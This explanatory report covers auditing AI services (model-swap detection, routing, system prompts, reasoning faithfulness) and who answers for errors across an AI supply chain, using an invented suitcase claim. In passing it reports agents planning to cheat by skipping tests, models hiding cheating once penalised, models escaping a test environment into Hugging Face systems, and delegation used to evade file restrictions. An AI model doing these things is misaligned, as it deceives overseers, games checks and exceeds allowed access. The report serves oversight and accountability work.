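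Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models on 62 repeatable failures, with 51.3 points, though the differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. A repair earns points if it works, even if it comes later than the original mistake. That is good enough for a company that wants its product fixed, but it may not settle a dispute between two companies over which of them caused the failure.

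### What a model's written reasoning is worth

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can reveal a lot to an auditor who has it. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which one of OpenAI's agents wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat by skipping tests of its code. Xu and Gao tested three general models on the 311 logs, and the models found the faulty step 56 to 59% of the time. When the reasoning was removed, those rates fell by 42 to 46 percentage points. The errors in those runs were often in the reasoning itself, so the drop probably overstates how much reasoning helps elsewhere.

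The main weakness of a model's stated reasoning is that it can leave out parts of the prompt that influenced the output. Training can make this worse. In research that Ezell and colleagues describe, developers penalised models for reasoning about ways to cheat, and the models could learn to hide the cheating instead of stopping it. An auditor should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model on the content of its reasoning. If so, a lack of misconduct in the reasoning is weak evidence that the model behaved well.

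Counterfactual replay, which reruns a model with and without a given input, can measure how often the model's reasoning leaves out that input's influence. Suppose a memory note tells the invented assistant that a customer is 74. The assistant suggests phoning instead of claiming online in 40 of 100 reruns with the note and 10 of 100 without it, so the note accounts for about 30 of those suggestions. If the reasoning mentions the customer's age in only six of the 100 runs with the note, it omits the influence in at least 24 of the 30. This result applies only to this note and this model, and the reasoning might mention a different note, such as one about an earlier claim, every time.

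A mention in the model's reasoning doesn't prove influence on the answer either. The reasoning might refer to the customer's age in every run while the advice stays the same with or without the note. Researchers can also test a particular line of reasoning by having the model rewrite it and continue from there, then checking whether the answer changes.

A model's written reasoning is most useful for choosing what to test. A claims prompt may contain dozens of parts, and an auditor may be able to test only ten by rerunning the model. The auditor can use the reasoning to decide which to test first, but some of the ten should be parts that don't appear in it, such as the customer's age.

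## What can users and outside auditors check?

To rerun a request with one part changed, a person needs the stored prompt, the right version of the model and permission to use both. The hypothetical customer with the damaged suitcase has only a sentence saying that the deadline has passed. Customers like this, and auditors without internal access, can test a service only by sending it questions and studying the answers.

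### Asking the model its name

The easiest test is to ask "Which model are you?", but the answer is weak evidence because the model generates it like any other text. The same is true of Grok's replies about its own instructions. If an integrator's template opens with "You are a claims assistant built on A-Large" and the router sends it to B-Large, B-Large will probably call itself A-Large. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive the customer, since the integrator may have written the line before the platform added a second model.

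The question may also go to a different model from the one that wrote the disputed answer, as could happen when ChatGPT's safety router chose a model for each message.

The model name in an API response is better evidence, because ordinary software fills it in. But whoever runs that software can make it return any name, and a reseller that swaps in a cheaper model has an incentive to report the expensive one.

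### Comparing two sets of answers

A better test relies on the service's answers to prompts rather than on what it reports about itself. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a copy of the model known to be genuine, then checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. This is called a two-sample test, and *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a cheap version for language models.

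Their most effective measure takes two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. The averages of these counts give a distance:

distance = (average match within the genuine set) + (average match within the service's set) − 2 × (average match between the sets)

Suppose every answer has ten tokens, and any two answers from the same set match in six places on average. If the service runs the genuine model, answers from different sets should also match in about six places, so the distance is 6 + 6 − 12 = 0. If they match in only four, the distance is 6 + 6 − 8 = 4. To check whether a distance of 4 could be due to chance, the tester can pool all the answers, repeatedly split them at random into two sets, and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance of 4 or more, the tester concludes that the service is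 not running the genuine model as it should.

Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered themselves, using 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages and an average of ten continuations of each. Some models added a hidden watermark to their text. Others were quantised, meaning their weights were stored with fewer digits to save memory and money. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test caught the typical alteration 77.4% of the time, though it did much worse on the mildest form of quantisation.

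Complete swaps were easier to catch. Among 13 models, the test detected every swap except some within Meta's Llama family. It detected swaps between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 75% of the time. Unfortunately, a host trying to cut costs would be most tempted to replace a large model with a smaller version from the same family.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints against the Llama weights that Meta had published. Each endpoint was one company's service for one of four Llama models. Eleven gave different answers from Meta's weights, while the test's 5% false-alarm rate would explain only one or two failures. Some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The results are too old to judge those companies by now, and a failed test doesn't prove cheating, because a watermark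 or a wrong setting also changes the answers.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines unofficial resellers, which have a stronger motive to cheat. It combines the two-sample test with fingerprinting, which measures how far a service's answers are from those of known models. It applied the test to three resellers and eight model configurations, using mathematics problems, science questions and harmful requests. One reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" both differed from OpenAI's official versions on mathematics and science, and the fingerprinting results broadly agreed. The paper warns against treating a pass as a certificate, since the test covers only the prompts the tester sent.

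For a closed model such as GPT-5, the genuine copy has to come from the developer's own service. The test can therefore expose a dishonest reseller but can't show that the developer is serving the model it advertises. An integrator could still save a set of the developer's answers and regularly test new answers against it to detect changes. Weekly tests at a 5% false-alarm rate would produce two or three false alarms a year, so the integrator should repeat a failed test before complaining.

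The suitcase customer can't use two-sample tests, because the claims assistant's answers depend on the integrator's template, the memory note and the retrieved policy as well as the model. A genuine copy of B-Large without that text would answer differently, and the customer would wrongly conclude that somebody had swapped the model. The tests suit the integrator, which can send identical prompts to two hosts.

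### Rare and targeted diversions

All these tests work best when a service diverts every request. If it diverts a share f at random, the chance that n requests include at least one diversion is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

The table gives the number of requests needed for a 95% chance, using rates from the cases described earlier.

| Case | Share diverted | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's misrouted Sonnet 4 requests, worst hour | 16% | 18 |
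| The same fault in its first weeks | 0.8% | 373 |
| Hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's estimate | 0.03% | about 10,000 |
| Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests on Google's cloud, at most | 0.0004% | about 750,000 |

These figures assume that requests are independent. Anthropic's misrouting was sticky, meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so sending 373 messages in one conversation would have been little better than sending one. The tester would have needed about 373 separate conversations.

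The main difficulty for an outside tester is guessing which subjects a company restricts and writing prompts about those. The 0.03% was not a random share of everyone's requests, because Anthropic aimed the limits at people building frontier AI models. An insurer could have sent a million questions about suitcases without triggering them. Money is a smaller obstacle, since 10,000 short requests would come to perhaps $50 at the cost of Gao and colleagues' audits.

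The calculation above assumes that the tester can recognise every diverted answer. A two-sample test compares sets of answers, so it doesn't identify individual diverted ones, and it quickly becomes less sensitive as diversions become rarer. If a share f of the answers comes from another model, the distance is f² times what it would be after a complete swap. In the ten-token example, a complete swap gives a distance of 4, while diverting one answer in ten gives 0.04, which random variation would easily hide unless the tester collected a very large sample.

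*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses this problem with a benchmark of 16 models from ten families. The benchmark covers both complete swaps and mixed routing, in which a reseller sends only part of the traffic to another model. For mixed routing, the paper's method estimates the share of traffic diverted, and the benchmark measures the estimate's accuracy. An estimated share would be more useful to a buyer than a pass or fail result because it would help them decide how much compensation to ask for.

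A dishonest host can also adapt to the tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses several methods, including diverting requests at random, revealing less information in each response, and evading benchmarks. For example, a host that recognised the Wikipedia snippets could run the genuine model for those and a cheaper one for all other prompts. Testers can make this harder by using prompts that look like their ordinary work, so an integrator has good reason to build its own test set.

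### Reading published system prompts

Statistical tests may show that something changed, but seldom what. Outsiders can read the instructions if a company publishes its system prompt, but few large developers publish theirs. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its chat apps but not for Claude Code, and xAI seems to have stopped updating its collection.

A published system prompt is also only part of what influences an answer. It may leave out the tool descriptions, which the model uses to decide when to look something up, and the router's rules, which are usually in code that the model never receives. Even the invented integrator's full template wouldn't show which of its 32 versions the model received for a particular customer's question.

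Another question is whether the published prompt is the one in use. Attestation could settle this, but the large providers don't offer it in their main services. Outsiders can use rougher methods, such as tricking a model into repeating its instructions. If many people using different tricks get the same long text word for word, the model is probably copying it rather than inventing it. Outsiders could also run the published prompt on the same model through the API and compare the answers with the app's, using a two-sample test. A match would be decent evidence that the app uses the published prompt, but a mismatch would be hard to interpret because the app may also add the date, memory notes and tools.

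Even so, publishing a dated history of Claude Code's prompt would have helped customers by showing the line about length to all of them, not only to those who extracted the text themselves. A public history also makes it harder for a company to change a prompt quietly and later forget the edit.

Trade secrecy is a weak reason for a large model developer to keep its prompts private, because the developer's most valuable secrets are in the weights and training methods, and outsiders often extract the prompts anyway. It is a better reason for a small integrator that builds on somebody else's model and may have little to sell beyond its prompts and the code around them. A competitor could copy a published template in an afternoon.

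Gaming is a more serious worry in some products than in others. Suppose the insurer's template tells the assistant to ask for receipts only when a claim exceeds €500. If the insurer published that line, it would soon receive many claims just under that amount. Attackers can exploit a visible safeguard in the same way, as Anthropic argued over Fable 5. But nobody can game the 60-day deadline by reading it, and customers need to know it.

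The insurer and the integrator could therefore publish the rules on what customers are entitled to and show the fraud checks only to an auditor. They could also publish a hash of the full prompt each time it changes, so outsiders would know the date of every edit and an auditor could later check the text on file against the hash.

### What more access would reveal

An auditor who has been given access can see more than the public, but how much more depends on the level of access. The table shows what an auditor could see in the suitcase case at each of four levels.

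| Access (invented example) | What an auditor could learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How often the assistant gets deadlines wrong | Why, and whose component failed |
| Logs | The search returned last year's policy on 14 April | The rules behind the search, and anything the software didn't log |
| Configuration | The search has no date filter | Whether anyone had noticed, and why nobody added one |
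| Staff-like access | An engineer had asked for a filter in February | Whatever staff never wrote down or mentioned |

Logs remove most of the sampling problem. If a platform diverts 0.03% of a million requests to another model and records each diversion, an auditor can find all 300 with one search of the log. Configuration access matters more when the log has the right model name but the model ran with a fault or under an unannounced rule. An auditor with both logs and configuration access could pick out the requests handled by one group of servers and run a two-sample test on those alone.

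Until recently, outside evaluators of the most advanced models had little access to developers' internal information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party evaluations have consisted of testing a version of the model through an API. It recommends embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. Banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already have inspectors on site.

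In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one person from METR, an evaluation nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's production systems. Even on site, the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

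### METR's staff at Anthropic

Anthropic announced a longer arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, but it decides what information belongs in them.

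METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It used that right to list the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

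For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. By contrast, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. The two reports cover different subjects, so this difference doesn't prove that deeper access leads to heavier redaction. That wouldn't be surprising, though, because people who see more secrets have more to leave out.

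Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against relying on evaluators' private judgment. She argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for auditing in the usual sense, because companies don't make standard claims about this risk that an auditor could verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring it. If she is right, a reader who sees only the evaluator's conclusion can't tell how much of it is evidence and how much is opinion.

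The objection is weaker for routing. An auditor with complete logs can check whether every answer either came from the model the customer requested or carried a notice, and can report the result as a number. The public would still have to trust the auditor's count.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms of access are narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

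Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December and examines how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception. Its staff can use a handful of models and read selected evaluations and many transcripts. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment. It controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and the report may not include results about internal-only models. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least see the gaps in its access.

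Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Mowshowitz quotes the publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

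This rule could matter a lot in an investigation of a model's instructions. Logs and configuration files rarely record the reason for an edit, and the person who made the edit may be the only source for it. Under Apollo's terms, a remark such as "we knew the new prompt made answers worse" would stay out of the report unless OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found a matching test result.

Critics have focused on access to people. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen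 its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff. Mowshowitz seems right that the programme is welcome but falls short of what Altman pledged.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to a report on its September principles (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but less sense for a faulty prompt that is giving customers wrong answers, because those customers need to know which answers to recheck.

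### Do these audits reach the router and the prompt?

Outside auditors mostly don't check which model answered a user or what standing instructions it had. METR's work at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run and its monitoring systems. Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce and Apollo are examining alignment. None of the four has the job of checking the model or instructions behind ChatGPT's answers. Charnock and colleagues likewise recommend starting with the AI that developers use internally, and leave other areas for later.

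That order is defensible, since the incidents that prompted these programmes happened inside the laboratories. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. The same is true of a product's router and prompts. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, as EconoTimes reports.

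METR might have broad enough access at Anthropic to examine product prompts if it chose to, but its October assessment was about the pace of research. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators.

None of these arrangements covers integrators or orchestration platforms. In the invented case, METR could spend a year at Developer B without seeing the template, the memory note or last year's policy, because they are on other companies' servers. The insurer would have to negotiate its own access with the integrator and the platform, preferably before signing the contract. It could borrow some of the terms: read access to the configuration as well as the logs, a right to rerun disputed requests, a list of anything the auditor asked for and didn't get, and a ban on redacting findings just because they are embarrassing. METR's first assessment at Anthropic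 took one person three weeks, and assessing a claims assistant with two models and one template should take less time.

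## Who should answer for an output that several companies shaped?

Suppose an auditor gets full access in the invented suitcase case and establishes what happened. The insurer had left last year's policy in its document store, the platform had never added the date filter that one of its engineers asked for in February, and the integrator had approved the formatting step that cut the answer short. Developer B's model had handled the text it received correctly. The customer believed the answer and gave up on a claim worth €400. When they complained on 1 June, the true deadline of 2 May had also passed.

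Every company has an excuse. The insurer could not see the prompt, the platform knows little about baggage cover, the integrator had tested the assistant with 200 questions, and Developer B had no control over which document the search returned.

### The problem of many hands

It can be hard to hold anyone responsible for a decision that many people shaped. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). People usually blame someone for a harm only if that person contributed to it, could have acted differently, and knew or should have known what might happen. A government decision can pass through dozens of officials, none of whom clearly meets all these conditions. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what they had done and what excuse they had. He rejected blaming the most senior official, who may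 have known nothing about the decision, and blaming the whole department, which lets its members escape individual blame.

Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) applied the idea to software and added three more barriers to accountability. People treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, returned to these barriers and described the difficulties that machine learning adds. The invented integrator could use all four barriers in one letter to the customer: several companies had a part in the answer, language models make mistakes, the assistant chose the words, and the contract excludes liability for errors.

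In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh pointed out that the many hands behind a product now often belong to separate companies, which pass data to one another while the product runs. Each company has an "accountability horizon", the point in the chain beyond which it cannot see. The hypothetical insurer cannot see past the platform's interface, and Developer B cannot see past the text that arrives at its servers.

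Many of the people who build these systems also think that responsibility lies elsewhere. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). The engineers often felt that the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were for the previous or next person in the chain to answer. Twenty-seven interviews can't show how common this attitude is, but it could cause the suitcase error. The engineer who wrote the search might have believed that customers would remove old documents, while the insurer believed that the search would skip them.

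*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, where each company can plausibly blame another. Responsibility also gets lost inside companies. *No One to Blame* (2026) sorts the conditions that prevent accountability into nine categories, including dilution among teams and managers as well as gaps between organisations. At the platform, for instance, one engineer asked for a date filter and somebody else decided what to build first.

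Most of this literature is conceptual. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), researchers have done relatively little to document the actual relationships between the companies.

### The company that chose the use

NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) summarises public comments on who should be accountable for AI. (The NTIA, a US agency, advises the president on telecommunications and information policy.) The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted regulators to focus on the organisations that deploy algorithms, because those organisations "make the most important decisions about how their algorithms impact society".

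The argument is that the deployer decides whether a model writes birthday poems or handles insurance claims, and the possible harm depends on that choice. The deployer can also test the product on its own cases and refuse to launch it. In the suitcase case there is also a practical reason: the insurer is the only company in the chain that has a contract with the customer, and the only one that can waive the deadline and pay the claim.

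But a deployer may have no way of knowing about a risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons. They may not realise they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several suppliers' technologies interact, in which case it appears only once the product is in use.

A mistake at OpenAI illustrates the second reason. On 10 January 2026, the company deliberately lowered two of ChatGPT's thinking-time settings and accidentally lowered a third, "Extended", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. It restored the third setting on 4 February. A business whose staff relied on that setting had chosen what to use ChatGPT for, but it couldn't have prevented the mistake, and OpenAI couldn't have told it about the mistake before discovering it.

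Large deployers can protect themselves by demanding records and compensation clauses in their contracts, but a small deployer, such as a dentist with a booking assistant, has to accept standard terms.

Deployers can also pass responsibility down to their own staff. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical health system whose AI assistant drafts visit notes and follow-up plans, while clinicians remain responsible for checking them. Several months later, the safety office notices a cluster of cases with late follow-up of abnormal test results, many of them involving the assistant. Investigators need to know how often clinicians accepted its drafts with few changes. If busy clinicians approve nearly everything, their responsibility is mainly nominal, and the organisation that set their workload should answer for the result.

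The insurer's excuse is weak. It knew the limit had changed to 60 days but left the old policy in the store, and a few test questions with dates might well have exposed the error before launch. It would have a much better excuse if the cause had been something like the Claude Code bug of March 2026, which dropped the model's earlier reasoning after an hour's break.

Some people would hold the integrator responsible instead, since it chose the parts and was best placed to test them together. That makes sense for faults in the assembly, such as the formatting step, but the customer has probably never heard of the integrator.

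### The company that trained the model

Other commenters gave NTIA good reasons to hold developers accountable. Developers make the critical early decisions, have knowledge that nobody else has, and may be best placed to manage certain risks. SaferAI, a nonprofit, listed measures that AI labs should take, including risk assessments before deployment and third-party audits of their models.

A developer can also fix a fault for everyone at once. Suppose B-Large tends to misread policies that contain two time limits, and 2,000 businesses use it. If each business needs 50 hours of testing to discover the problem, testing by all of them would take 100,000 hours, and any that didn't test would stay exposed. Developer B could find the fault once and retrain the model.

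The case for holding the developer responsible is strongest when only the developer can see the cause. Only Anthropic could have corrected the misrouting of Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, and Anthropic designed the original limits on Claude Fable 5 to be invisible. A rule that made deployers answer for either would have spared Anthropic and punished companies that could do nothing about them.

In the suitcase case, however, B-Large worked correctly. If Developer B had to pay the €400, it would have nothing to fix, and last year's policy would still be in the document store. Developer B could protect itself only by refusing to serve insurers or by monitoring their conversations closely, which many business customers would resist.

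Testing before release can't remove this difficulty, because the developer doesn't know every later use. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told NTIA that audits before release may miss how a system behaves in a particular setting. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, considered it insufficient to test a system only under the terms of its intended deployment. NTIA quotes that sentence twice, to support testing before release and to support accountability throughout a system's life. The sentence is about what to test, and doesn't show who the Alignment Research Center thought should compensate an injured customer.

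### Each company for its own part

Many commenters wanted responsibility to follow the system through its whole life, with each company answering according to its role. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a more recent paper, makes this view more exact by allocating responsibility according to contribution, knowledge, control and the capacity to prevent harm. It considers it incoherent to assign the whole outcome to one member of the chain when several contributed. It aims to include the suppliers in the analysis without excusing the organisation that uses the system.

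Here is how those criteria apply to the suitcase.

| Company (invented example) | Contribution | What it knew or could have found out | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Left the old policy in the store | The limit had changed to 60 days | Remove the document, or test with dated questions |
| Platform | Built a search with no date filter | An engineer had asked for a filter | Add one |
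| Integrator | Approved the formatting step | The step could cut conditions from an answer | Compare the text before and after it |
| Developer B | Supplied a model that repeated the 30-day limit | Nothing in the text marked the policy as out of date | Little or nothing |

Under this approach, each company is held responsible for what it could have repaired, so each has a reason to repair it. The approach also fits Thompson's preference for judging contributors one at a time. Regulators sometimes act on a similar idea. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* notes that the US Federal Communications Commission fined Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice. Lingo could have checked the calls it carried, regardless of who generated the voice.

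The approach is hardest to use when no single part is faulty. In the earlier invented example about medical claims, the integrator's new template and the platform's new choice of model caused most of the harm in combination. Each company could truthfully report that its own change had passed its tests. Whether either had a duty to test the two changes together depends on a contract, a law or a shared understanding of good practice. Companies can agree on such a duty much more easily before making the changes.

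Counting what a company knew when assigning responsibility also gives companies a reason to avoid learning about problems. The platform looks worse in the table because its engineer had asked for a filter. A rival that discouraged such requests could claim that nobody had noticed the problem. To avoid rewarding this, the test also has to count what a careful company would have found out.

NTIA recommends that developers tell deployers about intended uses, and that deployers report changes and actual effects back to developers. This would make it harder for either side to claim ignorance. In the invented chain, the insurer would tell the platform whenever it issued a new policy, and the platform would tell the insurer that its search ignored dates, either of which could have prevented the error.

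The customer would still struggle to claim from each company for its share of the responsibility. They would have to pursue three companies about the same suitcase, and they would need records that are on the platform's servers.

### All of them, to the injured person

The last option, joint and several liability, lets the customer claim the full €400 from any company that contributed to the error. The companies then divide the cost among themselves. None of the comments that NTIA quotes on this question proposes this, and the agency left the detailed allocation of responsibility to others.

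Ojewale and colleagues write that accountability requires identifiable actors, a way to question them, and the possibility of consequences. A person looking at a chat window can usually identify only one company. The companies behind it have the logs, the contracts and the lawyers, so they can much more easily work out each company's share of responsibility.

Suppose they settle on 30% for the insurer, 50% for the platform and 20% for the integrator. The table shows what happens if the platform then goes bankrupt.

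| Who bears the €400 (invented example) | Each company for its own part | All jointly answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | €120 | €240 |
| Integrator | €80 | €160 |
| Customer | €200 | €0 |

In the second column, the remaining companies cover the platform's €200 in proportion to their own shares. This seems fairer to the customer, who had no part in choosing the platform. But it could be harsh on the integrator, which pays twice its share because another company failed. If Developer B were jointly answerable too, it might have to pay for a document it had never seen, because it had the most money. Developers might respond by raising prices or turning away small integrators.

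Thompson's objection to blaming a whole department also applies here. If the companies always split the cost by a fixed formula, none of them needs to find out what went wrong, and they may never build the date filter.

Both problems become smaller if a company can avoid responsibility by showing that its part did not contribute. Developer B, for example, could present the prompt it received, the model's output and a signed record of the version that ran. This rule puts the burden of proof on the company that holds the evidence and gives every company in the chain a reason to keep good records.

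These positions can be partly combined, because deciding who will put things right for the customer is separate from deciding which companies bear the cost. For the suitcase, it makes sense for the insurer to pay the claim at once and then recover part of the cost from the platform and the integrator, according to what each knew and controlled. If each company answers only for its own part, the customer has to wait for the investigation. Holding only the insurer responsible gets the customer paid, but gives the platform little reason to repair its search unless the contract lets the insurer recover the money.

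The arrangement works less well if the deployer is tiny, insolvent or hard to find. Joint responsibility matters most in those cases.

### What developers tell their models and customers

Model developers have published their own division of roles. OpenAI announced the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Companies that build on the models direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by OpenAI and those companies. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the ranking of instructions, which OpenAI calls the chain of command, is fundamentally unchanged from earlier versions.

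A public standard helps separate one company's failures from another's. If a GPT model breaks a rule that OpenAI calls unbreakable, the failure is OpenAI's, even if a customer's prompt provoked it. Other rules are defaults that a customer may change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) puts truthfulness among the defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. An integrator that wrote such an instruction would have chosen deliberately, and the rendered prompt would contain the evidence.

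However, the Spec does not guarantee how a model will behave. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also points out that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which includes memory, monitoring and other layers. Most of what went wrong in the suitcase case happened in such layers.

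The chain of command ranks instructions by the channel they arrive in, regardless of who wrote them, to determine which ones a model should follow. In OpenAI's October 2025 version, the model collects all the instructions that might apply, then drops any that conflict with a higher-ranked one, are replaced by a later message of the same rank, or look like mistakes.

In the invented chain, the integrator's template and the insurer's two lines have the same rank because both go in the system prompt. Suppose the insurer's line reads "Baggage claims: 60 days" and a leftover sample in the template reads "Baggage claims: 30 days". If the software sends the two texts as separate messages with the template last, the model should follow the template unless there are signs of a mistake. The insurer has the right to set the deadline, but nothing in the system prompt indicates this.

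The same applies to documents. Tool outputs have no authority by default, but in October 2025 OpenAI clarified that a model may sometimes treat them as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. An assistant has to rely on documents to be useful, since a customer who asks about a deadline wants an answer based on the policy document. But this means whoever leaves a document in the store can shape the answer almost as much as the person who writes the prompt.

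Anthropic says Claude should weigh the wishes of Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its API, and the end users. It compares an operator to a relatively trusted employer, within limits Anthropic sets. Operators must agree to Anthropic's usage policies, and by doing so take on responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms.

That is simple when one company is the operator. If Developer B used similar terms, the platform would probably have accepted them, because it holds the account. But the integrator would have written most of the operator's text, and the insurer would have decided what the model was used for, perhaps without seeing the terms.

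Developers have an interest in rules that make customers responsible for how they use a model. Dividing responsibility this way is still reasonable for many faults, including this one. But the rules are agreements between companies, and the person with the damaged suitcase never accepted them.

### When a model wrote the faulty instruction

In the earlier variation on the invented case, B-Large leaves the word "damaged" out of its instruction to the sub-agent and gets back the shorter limit for delayed baggage. No person wrote the instruction or read it before it took effect.

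The instruction got its authority from the software. OpenAI's ranking gives no authority to a model's own messages, but once the software copies the instruction into the sub-agent's prompt as a message from the user or application builder, the sub-agent should follow it as if a person had sent it.

People who think the deployer should answer would still hold the insurer responsible, whoever wrote the instruction, because it chose to put the assistant in front of its customers. An advantage of this view is that the customer always has someone to ask.

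The case against Developer B is stronger than before, because leaving out an important word is a fault in the model's work, and better training could make it rarer in every product that uses B-Large. Developers are also starting to run the delegation themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol with a test feature that lets the model hand work to sub-agents within a single API request. If an integrator uses a feature like that, the developer controls both the model and at least some of the software that passes on its instructions.

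The integrator also had some control. It could have known that models write incomplete instructions, because Anthropic had described the problem in June 2025, even though it could not have known that B-Large would omit "damaged" on 14 April. It could have required every instruction to name the type of claim, or had ordinary code fill it in. The integrator is responsible because it let a model write the instruction without such a check. A person made that decision, and an auditor can examine it.

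How the cost should be divided depends on how often B-Large leaves the claim type out of its instructions. If it does so in one of every 10,000, a careful integrator might reasonably miss the problem in testing, and most of the responsibility would move to Developer B or to nobody. If it does so in one of every 20, a test of 200 questions that each produced an instruction would contain about ten examples, and the integrator should have caught the problem.

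A model can also write an instruction that breaks a rule. Suppose the integrator's prompt forbids B-Large to open other customers' files, and B-Large instructs a sub-agent to open them. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 Model Spec has a new note that GPT should not get around restrictions by delegating. A developer that publishes such a rule has accepted that its model should obey it, so the developer would find it hard to blame the integrator's wording. The platform would still have to explain why its software gave the sub-agent access to those files.

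## How does European Union law divide the duties?

Two EU laws bear on a case like the damaged suitcase. The AI Act gives companies duties that apply before any harm occurs, according to their role in supplying or using an AI system. The new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, covers compensation for harm caused by defective products. The invented customer would probably get no help from either, because the AI Act's main duties cover only uses it classes as high-risk, and the directive does not cover purely financial loss. But the insurer could take on the Act's heaviest duties if it gave the same assistant a different job, even if nobody changed the software.

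### Roles in the AI Act

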